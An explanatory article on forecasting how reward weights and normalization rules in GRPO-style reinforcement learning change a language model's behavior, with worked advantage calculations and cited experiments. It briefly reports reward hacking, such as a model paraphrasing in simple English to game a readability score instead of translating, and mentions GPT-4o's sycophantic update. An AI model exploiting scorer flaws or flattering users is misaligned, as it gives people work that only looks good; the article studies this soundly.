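# Predicting how changes to reward weights and normalization will change a model's behavior

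## What reward weights are and what a forecast of their effect would say

A reward weight is a number that sets how much one scoring rule counts when a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning. Developers often use several scoring rules, such as one that checks whether an answer is correct and another that checks whether it is short. The training process multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and pushes the model toward responses with a high total. Developers can change a weight by editing one number in a configuration file, but to find out what the change does, they normally have to run the training, which is slow and expensive for a large model. They would therefore like to know beforehand what the model will do differently.

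### Training on scored responses

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model a policy when they describe it this way. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model, and repeats a cycle. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each response a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted policy writes new responses for the next round. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this is simpler than reinforcement learning for robots or games because a whole response counts as a single action, usually gets a single score, and doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

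Some scores come from a program, which in mathematics can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Helpfulness can't be checked this way, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, on judgments about which of two responses is better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both methods. The company used rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic, a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

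All these scores are proxies for what the developer wants. Overoptimization means raising a proxy score past the point where true quality starts to fall. The problem isn't visible from the training curve alone, because the proxy score keeps rising.

### Why there are several components, and what a weight is

Users want more from a response than a correct answer, so developers have added rewards for other concerns. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, mentions efficiency, safety, coherence and gender bias among them. The common rewards are simple. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, an accuracy reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. A format reward works the same way but checks whether the response follows a required layout. Length rewards vary more. Some favor a target length,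 and others favor shorter responses as long as accuracy does not suffer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of an instruction with many constraints, where each constraint can have its own checker and reward.

Each such score is a reward component, written $r_i$. The composite reward is the weighted sum

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

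and the nominal weight $w_i$ is the coefficient that the developer writes in front of component $i$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the DeepSeek report, had two components, accuracy and format, with equal weights. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project that trained models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gave a weight of 0.2 to staying in the right language and 0.1 to format. Its language score was already a mixture, with 0.6 of it coming from the reasoning and 0.4 from the rest of the output, so some weights sat inside other weights.

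A composite reward can combine its components in ways other than a plain sum. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, combined a reward model's score with a length penalty that lowered the score of an over-long response only if that score was positive. The effect of the length penalty in such a design depends on the reward model's score, so a weight alone does not describe it.

### The objective and the KL penalty

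If training pursued nothing but the composite reward, the policy could drift a long way from the reference model and lose abilities that no component measures. Many developers therefore charge the policy for moving. With the charge included, the objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average composite reward over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

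$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible responses to a prompt. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows quickly when the policy makes common what the reference model treats as rare. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of one half, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

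The coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the favored response scores 1 and the other 0, the move has raised the average reward by 0.4, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is about 0.015. Published values vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, while *ReasonXL* removed the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 also replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy stayed close to a recent version of itself but could still end up far from where it began.

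A weight's effect depends on its size relative to the other weights and β. Doubling every $w_i$ and β doubles the whole objective but does not change the best policy. A forecast for "a brevity weight of 0.5" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the other weights and β.

### Rollout groups and advantages

A score of 0.7 is excellent on a hard problem but poor on an easy one, so a training algorithm needs a standard for calling a score high or low. Older algorithms trained an extra network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another, using less compute. These responses form a rollout group, for which *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using GRPO to train the specialist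 models that DeepSeek later merged into one.

For each response GRPO computes an advantage, which says how much better than its group the response scored. It is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy has written four answers to a mathematics problem. Each answer scores 1 or 0 for correctness, which has weight 1, and 1 or 0 for brevity, which has weight 0.5. The composite rewards are 1 for the answer that is right but long, 1.5 for the one that is right and short, 0.5 for the one that is wrong but short, and 0 for the one that is wrong and long. Their mean is 0.75, so the deviations are 0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.75. The average of the squared deviations is 0.3125, and its square root, 0.559, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation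 by 0.559 gives the advantages in the middle column of the table. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a brevity weight of 2.

| Answer | Composite, brevity weight 0.5 | Advantage | Composite, brevity weight 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 1.0 | +0.45 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| Right, short | 1.5 | +1.34 | 3.0 | +1.34 |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | −0.45 | 2.0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, long | 0.0 | −1.34 | 0.0 | −1.34 |

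A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update, though a limit called clipping keeps any single update small. The policy learns to prefer the long correct answer to the short wrong one at the lower weight, and the short wrong answer at the higher weight. The preference switches at a weight of exactly 1, where both answers have an advantage of zero.

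The calculation above finds the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Liu and colleagues give an example whose numbers come from dividing by one fewer, which would shrink every advantage in the table by about 13 percent without changing any sign. When all the responses in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the reward provides no training signal from that prompt.

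### A new weight, a new scale, a new normalization rule

Developers use the phrase "changing the reward balance" for different kinds of changes, which call for different forecasts. The simplest is a change to one weight, such as raising the coefficient on brevity from 0.5 to 2 and leaving everything else the same.

Changing a component's scale can have the same effect without changing any weight. If someone rewrites the brevity scorer to award 0 to 4 points instead of 0 to 1 and leaves the weight at 0.5, the composite rewards become those in the right half of the table, and the short wrong answer now scores higher than the long correct one. Components often start on unequal scales. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, where a model learned to call outside software, the format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3.

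Changing the normalization rule changes how scores become advantages, even if the scores and weights stay the same. The GRPO formula above uses the sum-then-normalize rule, which adds the components and then divides the total by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues propose per-component normalization, which centers each component and divides it by its own standard deviation before the weighted addition. Under that rule, rewriting the brevity scorer has no effect, because the division removes the extra factor of 4. The long correct answer gets +0.5 and the short wrong one gets −0.5. The same weights and scorers can therefore produce opposite preferences under the two rules, so a forecaster has to know which rule the training code applies.

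### What a forecast can claim

Suppose a developer plans to raise the brevity weight and asks a colleague what will happen. The colleague might say, "Responses will get shorter. The average length will fall by a third and accuracy by one or two points. The model will stop stating its assumptions. Most of this will happen in the first 200 steps." The figures are invented, but the forecast covers the direction of the change, its size, the specific behaviors affected, and the timing. Some of these are much harder to predict than others.

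The direction in which each measured component moves is the easiest part to forecast, at least for the component whose weight has gone up. If training reaches the exact maximum of the objective, that component's average cannot fall. Suppose the weight on brevity rises and the new best policy is less brief than the old one. The old policy was best under the old weight, and because it is briefer it gains more from the increase, so it would still score higher than the new policy, which is a contradiction. The argument covers only the component with the new weight, and real runs may not reach the maximum. For the other components, the direction depends on which qualities go together in the policy's responses. If its shorter answers are wrong more often, accuracy will fall.

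The size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction, because it depends on β, the other weights, how much the policy's responses vary and how long training lasts. For example, DeepSeek-R1's developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and experiments with and without it showed that it slightly reduced performance. A careful person might have guessed that forcing the model to reason in one language would reduce performance, but it took experiments to show that the loss was small enough to accept in exchange for readable reasoning.

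Behaviors that no component measures are even harder to predict, because the forecaster has to think of them first. The language reward was a response to one such behavior. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on accuracy and format alone, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which neither component measured. Unmeasured habits can spread through the way GRPO assigns credit. *DeepSeekMath* explains that when the score comes at the end of a response, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. Zhai and colleagues observe that a checker, by contrast, looks at only a few positions. If the short correct answers in a group also happen to leave out caveats, the update makes leaving out caveats more probable too. Some side effects are welcome. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites work in which models trained on accuracy alone, with a well-designed prompt, quickly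 picked up the desired format as well. But the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic is reason enough to look for side effects before release, although Lambert's account of it doesn't blame a reward weight.

Timing also matters, because a forecast can be right about the end of a run but wrong about step 200, where a developer may stop. DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Its developers had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the scorer. Changes to other settings can also cause sudden shifts that look like effects of a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200 because the developers had raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

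A forecast can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, and varied the weights on several dimensions of quality. With a Qwen model, heavier weights partly steered quality in the intended direction, but something else changed every time. A forecast of the direction alone would have been partly right, while a forecast of no side effects would have been wrong. Under the 3:1:1 weighting, a Llama model collapsed into a narrow range of outputs and went from mostly following the notation's rules to mostly breaking them. The paper concludes that the effectiveness of weighting depends on a model's architecture. Two models are weak evidence for that, since Llama and Qwen also differ in their training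 data, but they show that a forecast tested on one model may not hold for another.

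## Measuring how much each reward component counts

A forecast has to start from how much each reward component counts now, and the nominal weights are a poor guide to that. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) found the same problem in Colorado's school ratings, which are weighted sums of several scores. For high schools, the weights are 40 percent for students' growth, 30 percent for their achievement and 30 percent for their readiness for college or work. Growth nevertheless had the least influence on the ratings, accounting for 28.7 percent of their variance against 38.8 percent for achievement, because schools differ much less in growth than in achievement.

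The same thing happens in a rollout group. Advantages depend only on the differences between responses, so a component counts to the extent that its scores differ. The simplest measure of this is the effective weight,

$$e_i = w_i\,\sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation within the group. Shear and Nath use the term for the share of variance, which also takes account of how the scores go together, but the two measures often agree. Multiplying Colorado's weights by the standard deviations gives growth 30 percent of the total and achievement 37 percent.

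### Components that vary too little or too much

In the earlier example of four answers to a mathematics problem, correctness had weight 1 and brevity 0.5. Two answers were right and two were short, so both components had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the effective weights were 0.5 for correctness and 0.25 for brevity.

Now suppose that all four answers are right. Correctness adds 1 to every score and to the group's mean, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. Its effective weight is zero, and raising its nominal weight to 100 would change nothing on this prompt. Only brevity affects the advantages. The short answers score 1.5 and the long ones 1, so the mean is 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the advantages are +1 and −1. They would still be +1 and −1 if the brevity weight were 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the weight. A small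 nominal weight therefore doesn't keep a component's influence small in groups where nothing else varies.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) discusses groups where the answers are all correct or all incorrect, using a reward that combines accuracy with diversity. In these groups, the diversity score can supply some variance, which allows learning to continue.

If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, a pass/fail component has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight, that is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one or seven pass, and zero when all or none do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when a pass/fail score is the only reward, this standard deviation is also the length of GRPO's update for the prompt. Prompts that the policy solves about half the time therefore produce the largest updates.

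A component with a large spread dominates the sum. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), while the third is only weakly correlated with each of them (0.11). But the third has a much larger scale, and its variance alone makes up 91.1 percent of the variance of the total. The first two rewards therefore hardly affect the ranking, even though they are high for the same responses.

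### The correlation between a component and the advantage

Effective weights leave out one thing that a forecaster needs, which is whether the components pull together or against each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a formula that includes it. Let $R$ be the sum of the components, with any weights already multiplied in, and let σ be its standard deviation. The advantage $A$ is $R$ minus its mean, divided by σ. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the covariance of component $i$ with the advantage is its covariance with $R$, divided by σ. Since $R$ contains component $i$ itself as well as all the others,

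$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma}$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so only $\sigma_i$ remains to divide by:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Ichihara and colleagues state the result for an unlimited number of samples. The same formula holds for a real group when it uses that group's own statistics, which vary from one group to the next.

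Ichihara and colleagues simulate two reward components with standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the components are uncorrelated and each has a nominal weight of 1, the total has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a standard deviation σ of 5.10. The first component's correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10, or about 0.98. The advantages therefore follow the second component almost perfectly, despite the equal weights.

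Now suppose the components conflict, with a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance is −0.5 × 1 × 5 = −2.5. The variance of the total falls to 26 − 5 = 21, so σ is 4.58, and the first component's correlation with the advantage becomes (1 − 2.5)/4.58, or about −0.33. Responses that score well on the first component tend to have negative advantages.

For a small training step, the sign of a component's correlation with the advantage shows whether the component's average will rise or fall. If an update multiplies each response's probability by 1 + ηA, where η is a small step size and A is the response's advantage, the component's average changes by η times its covariance with the advantage. A component with a negative correlation therefore goes down, even if its weight is positive. Real updates only approximate this rule, because all responses share the network's parameters and changing the probability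 of one affects others.

If the first component has weight $w$, its covariance with the total is $w - 2.5$, so increasing $w$ past 2.5 makes the component rise instead of fall.

| Weight on component 1 | Correlation of component 1 with the advantage | Correlation of component 2 with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who doubles the weight from 1 to 2 will still see the component fall, but more slowly. This is consistent with the earlier argument that raising a component's weight cannot lower its average at the optimum. That argument compares the new policy with the one the old weight would have produced, and both can score lower on the component than the model did before training. If two components have effective weights $e_1$ and $e_2$, the first component rises when $e_1 + \rho e_2$ is positive, where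 $\rho$ is the correlation between the two components.

Shear and Nath prefer to measure influence by shares of variance, which add up to 100 percent. In the conflicting example, the first component's share is (1 − 2.5)/21, or −7 percent, and the second's is 107 percent. They object to plain correlations with the total because an indicator can look influential just by correlating with other indicators. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that the dispute has no clean resolution, because a component's unique contribution to the variance of a composite is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

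A reward component's correlation with the advantage is useful for predicting whether its score will rise. For example, a format score with a tiny weight will rise if well-formatted answers are usually the correct ones, and the correlation shows this. The effective weight is more useful for predicting what would happen if the developer removed the format reward, and a tiny effective weight suggests that little would change.

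### Testing the formula on a bandit problem

Ichihara and colleagues tested whether GRPO gives too little weight to low-variance components in practice. They compared it with Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with their own method, MO-GRPO, which normalizes each component separately.

The first test was a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Each of the 50 arms had an average payoff drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The three rewards were the payoff plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. A tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second to make the two conflict. A small neural network chose the arms and was trained for 5,000 steps with groups of eight samples, using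 five random seeds. GRPO and Dr. GRPO failed to learn the second and third rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

The result is weaker evidence about trade-offs than it first appears, because all three rewards depend on the same underlying payoff. The same arm has the highest average under all three, and they conflict only because of noise. The bandit shows that a noisy scorer can mask the signal from a precise one.

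It also shows how the correlation formula can mislead. Moving to a better arm raises all three rewards, but if the policy picks every arm equally often, the second reward's correlation with the advantage is about −0.34, which wrongly suggests that training will push that reward down. The policy can change which arm it picks but not the noise, so the part of the covariance that comes from noise doesn't help predict where training will go. With a language model, a forecaster can check for such noise by scoring the same responses twice. If the scores change much between runs, the useful covariance is the one between each response's average scores.

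### Translation into readable Japanese

In the second test, Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. They weighted two rewards equally: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout GRPO training of the Japanese model Sarashina. Separately, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

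| Model | Training | Win rate | Readability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama | GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | None | 50.0% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 53.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 69.6% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 88.8% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
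| Sarashina | None | 50.0% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Under GRPO, Llama's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it paraphrased the passage in simple English instead of translating it into Japanese. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy, not far below the 0.69 for MO-GRPO's Japanese translation of the same passage.

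Accuracy fell under GRPO in all three models, as the formula would predict if accuracy and readability conflict strongly enough. Across Llama's test translations, readability varied roughly three times as much as accuracy. Those spreads were measured across different passages, but if the ratio was similar among several translations of one passage, accuracy would fall whenever its correlation with readability was below about −0.33. The explanation is plausible because the two scores were negatively correlated during MO-GRPO training.

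The formula doesn't predict the size of the effect. It gives the same correlations for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because dividing all of a group's advantages by one number leaves correlations unchanged, yet Llama's readability reached 0.90 under GRPO and only 0.77 under Dr. GRPO. The KL penalty may explain the gap. Both runs used β = 0.04, but GRPO also divides rewards by a standard deviation of about 0.2, which makes them about five times larger relative to the penalty. Model size and family matter too. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.69, and accuracy didn't fall.

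In English–Chinese translation, much of the damage under GRPO came from a flaw in the scorer. Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs went from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent under GRPO and 5.6 percent under MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for answering in another language, GRPO's share dropped to 1.2 percent and its win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Letting one component dominate did most of its harm when that component was easy to exploit. Sarashina's results are consistent with this, since GRPO lowered its accuracy but the judge still preferred its translations to the untrained model's.

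In a third experiment, on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favor long responses, and the other favored responses close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36, even though the length reward had a positive weight. MO-GRPO left both scores nearly unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, so the model may also learn very little when the influence of two conflicting rewards is evened out.

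Ichihara and colleagues treat a large spread as a hazard, but Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat it as a sign of a strong learning signal and low variance as a sign of noise. Their training method gives each component a weight equal to its share of the total effective weight, $w_i\sigma_i / \sum_j w_j\sigma_j$. Either reading can be correct, because an effective weight measures how much influence a component has but not whether that influence is desirable. The widest spread in the bandit was pure noise, whereas a wide spread on a correctness check means that the policy gets some answers right and could learn from them.

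### What to log, and how soon it goes out of date

The raw material is a table with one row per response, giving the prompt, the response and each component's score before weighting. Four figures are worth computing from it:

- each component's standard deviation within each rollout group, averaged over groups and multiplied by its nominal weight
- the fraction of groups in which the component doesn't vary at all
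- the correlation between each pair of components within groups
- each component's covariance with the advantage, using the advantages that the training code actually computed

Default logs don't include each reward component's standard deviation within groups. *GRPO*, a page in the documentation for the Swift training library, lists a standard deviation for each component, but Swift computes it across all completions in the batch. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the logged standard deviation for correctness is 0.5, even though correctness doesn't vary within any group and so has no influence. Swift also logs `reward_std`, the total reward's standard deviation, but computes it within groups, so comparing it with the per-component figures is misleading. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same name for the total reward's standard deviation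 over the full batch. Both libraries log the fraction of samples whose total reward has no spread, but a single component can be constant in every group without affecting that fraction.

The fix takes little extra work because the scores already exist. Swift can save a table of completions with each reward listed separately, and TRL lets a reward function log extra numbers. The saved table is easier to use for pairwise correlations, which require all the components' scores in one place.

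The samples should come from the current policy, with the same prompts, group size and sampling temperature that training will use. One group of eight responses is far too few, because an estimated correlation near zero then has a standard error of almost 0.4. Pooling 200 such groups reduces it to about 0.03. Splitting the figures by type of prompt also helps. In the translation data, the standard deviation of Llama's accuracy score was 0.047 on speech and 0.093 on social media posts, so the same nominal weight counted about twice as much on the posts.

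These figures describe one policy, so they can change during training. Hu and colleagues' coding experiments show how quickly the components' order of influence can change. Their reward gave a weight of 0.25 to running without errors and 0.60 to passing every test. The effective weights in this table are calculated from the success rates they report, using a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a success rate $p$.

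| Qwen coding model | Runs without errors | Effective weight | Passes every test | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, untrained | 61.4% | 0.12 | 1.8% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, after GRPO | 87.7% | 0.08 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 80.7% | 0.10 | 14.9% | 0.21 |

For the small untrained model, running without errors counted for more than passing the tests, despite having less than half the nominal weight. After training, the order was reversed. In the larger model, passing the tests counted for more from the start. These numbers are rough because they include differences between problems as well as within groups, and because 1.8 percent is only four problems out of 228.

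Correlations between components also drift. For example, accuracy and readability conflicted less as MO-GRPO training went on. But old measurements can still be useful. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on translation data from 2021, and kept them fixed throughout training. This prevented the collapse into easy text almost as well as recomputing them for every group.

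How often to repeat the measurement depends on how close the scores are to their floor or ceiling. When a pass rate climbs from 50 to 70 percent, the component's standard deviation falls by 8 percent, but a climb from 90 to 99 percent cuts it by two-thirds. Summaries about every 50 steps may be enough in the middle of the range, but a component near either end needs checking more often. Any forecast should use fresh samples from the checkpoint where the new weights will take effect.

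## Working out what a change of normalization will do

A developer can use a saved table of scores to forecast part of what a new normalization rule will do. The rule changes only how scores are converted into advantages, not the responses or their scores, so the developer can compute the advantages under both rules and compare them before training. Some results follow from algebra alone and hold for every table of scores.

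### What each rule ignores

The table below shows how common changes in the scoring code affect six rules when the model's responses stay the same. In the table, c is a positive number. Batch-wide normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all responses in a training batch, across prompts, while GRPO uses only the scores from a single rollout group.

| Rule | Add a constant to a component | Multiply all components by c | Multiply one component by c | Weight applied before the rule | Weight applied after the rule |
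|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum with a KL penalty | Same best policy | Same as dividing β by c | Same as multiplying its weight by c | Takes effect | Does not apply |
| Sum-then-normalize (GRPO) | No effect | No effect | Same as multiplying its weight by c | Takes effect | Rescales all advantages alike |
| Centering without dividing | No effect | Multiplies all advantages by c | Same as multiplying its weight by c | Takes effect | Same effect as before |
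| Per-component normalization | No effect | No effect | No effect | Cancels out | Takes effect |
| Batch-wide normalization of the sum | No effect | No effect | Same as multiplying its weight by c | Takes effect | Rescales all advantages alike |
| Clipping or squashing each component | Can erase the component | Can change the balance | Can change the balance | Can disappear at the limit | Takes effect |

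Subtracting the mean cancels a constant only if every response in the comparison receives it. Suppose a scorer adds a bonus to all responses to easy prompts. GRPO cancels the bonus because it compares responses to the same prompt. Batch-wide normalization doesn't, so a poor response to an easy prompt can end up with a positive advantage. Constants also matter when one reward component determines whether another applies. In the Rufus-Air recipe, the length penalty applies only to responses with a positive reward-model score, so adding a constant to that score would change which responses get the penalty.

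Multiplying every score by the same factor matters only if the normalization rule never divides that factor out. With a raw sum or centering alone, and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.04, multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.004. Without a KL penalty, the factor only makes the updates larger, and Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of that increase by dividing each parameter's update by a running average of its recent size.

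Clipping is the hardest rule to reason about because it treats large and small scores differently. If the code clips each score to between −1 and 1, a correctness score of 0 or 1 passes through unchanged. But if someone adds 1 to that score, its possible values become 1 and 2, which both clip to 1, so correctness no longer affects the reward. Ranking discards even more information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that replaces reward-model scores with their ranks, so any change to the scorer that preserves the order of the responses has no effect.

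Clipping goes back to DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one step size would suit every game. As a result, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man (100 points or more) counted no more than eating a pellet (25 points). If every reward in a game is above 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, not how much, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The 2016 paper proposed PopArt, which rescales the network's learning targets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and adjusts the last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), an agent with PopArt reached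 a median of 110 percent of human performance with clipping and 101 percent without it. A baseline without PopArt reached about 60 percent with clipping and near zero without it.

### Normalizing each component separately

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, combines per-component normalization, which MO-GRPO also uses, with a batch-wide step. The first stage gives response $j$ the advantage

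$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation of component $i$ come from the group. The second stage divides all the advantages in the batch by their common standard deviation, so that they don't grow as developers add components.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with an example that has two responses per group and two pass/fail rewards. In one group, the first response passes neither check and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the deviations from it are −0.5 and +0.5. The standard deviation, dividing by one fewer than the number of responses, is 0.71. GRPO divides the deviations by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. In another group, the first response passes neither check and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The deviations double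 to −1 and +1 and the standard deviation doubles to 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71.

| Totals | Sum-then-normalize | Centering only | Per-component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |

With two responses, per-component normalization gives a bigger advantage for passing both checks because each check contributes 0.71. GRPO's advantages depend only on which response has the higher total. If one response passes only a check with weight 1 and the other passes only a check with weight 0.99, GRPO assigns +0.71 and −0.71, while per-component normalization assigns about +0.007 and −0.007.

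Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information by giving different combinations of rewards the same advantage. One of their examples doesn't support this. They describe three responses that each pass exactly one of two checks, and state that per-component normalization would give these responses nonzero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages are zero, as in GRPO, because each response's score on one check is 1 minus its score on the other, so the two normalized scores cancel. The advantages become nonzero only if the weights differ.

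*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores. It proves that under sum-then-normalize, if the other responses in the group stay fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its total. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since a developer who chooses a weighted sum is treating responses with equal totals as equally good. A stronger objection is that the weights often don't express what the developer meant, because the components have different spreads.

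With per-component normalization, a component's contribution to the advantage has a standard deviation equal to its weight in every group where the component varies, and is zero in the other groups. Its average influence is therefore its weight times the fraction of groups in which it varies.

A developer can also translate weights from one rule to the other. Within a group, dividing a component by its standard deviation is the same as dividing its weight in the sum by that number. Using the old effective weights as the new weights therefore keeps the balance the same when switching from sum-then-normalize to per-component normalization. In the earlier example of two conflicting components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, equal weights in the sum gave the first component a correlation of −0.33 with the advantage. Keeping equal weights under per-component normalization is like raising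 the first component's weight in the sum from 1 to 5. Its correlation becomes +0.50, so the component would rise instead of fall. Weights of 1 and 5 after normalization would approximately preserve the old balance, but not exactly, because standard deviations vary from group to group.

The switch can be a one-line change. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, setting `multi_objective_aggregation` to `"normalize_then_sum"` turns on GDPO in the TRL library. The listed weights stay the same, but they now apply to rewards that have already been normalized. Normalization cancels any weight written into a scorer, such as awarding 0.2 points instead of 1.

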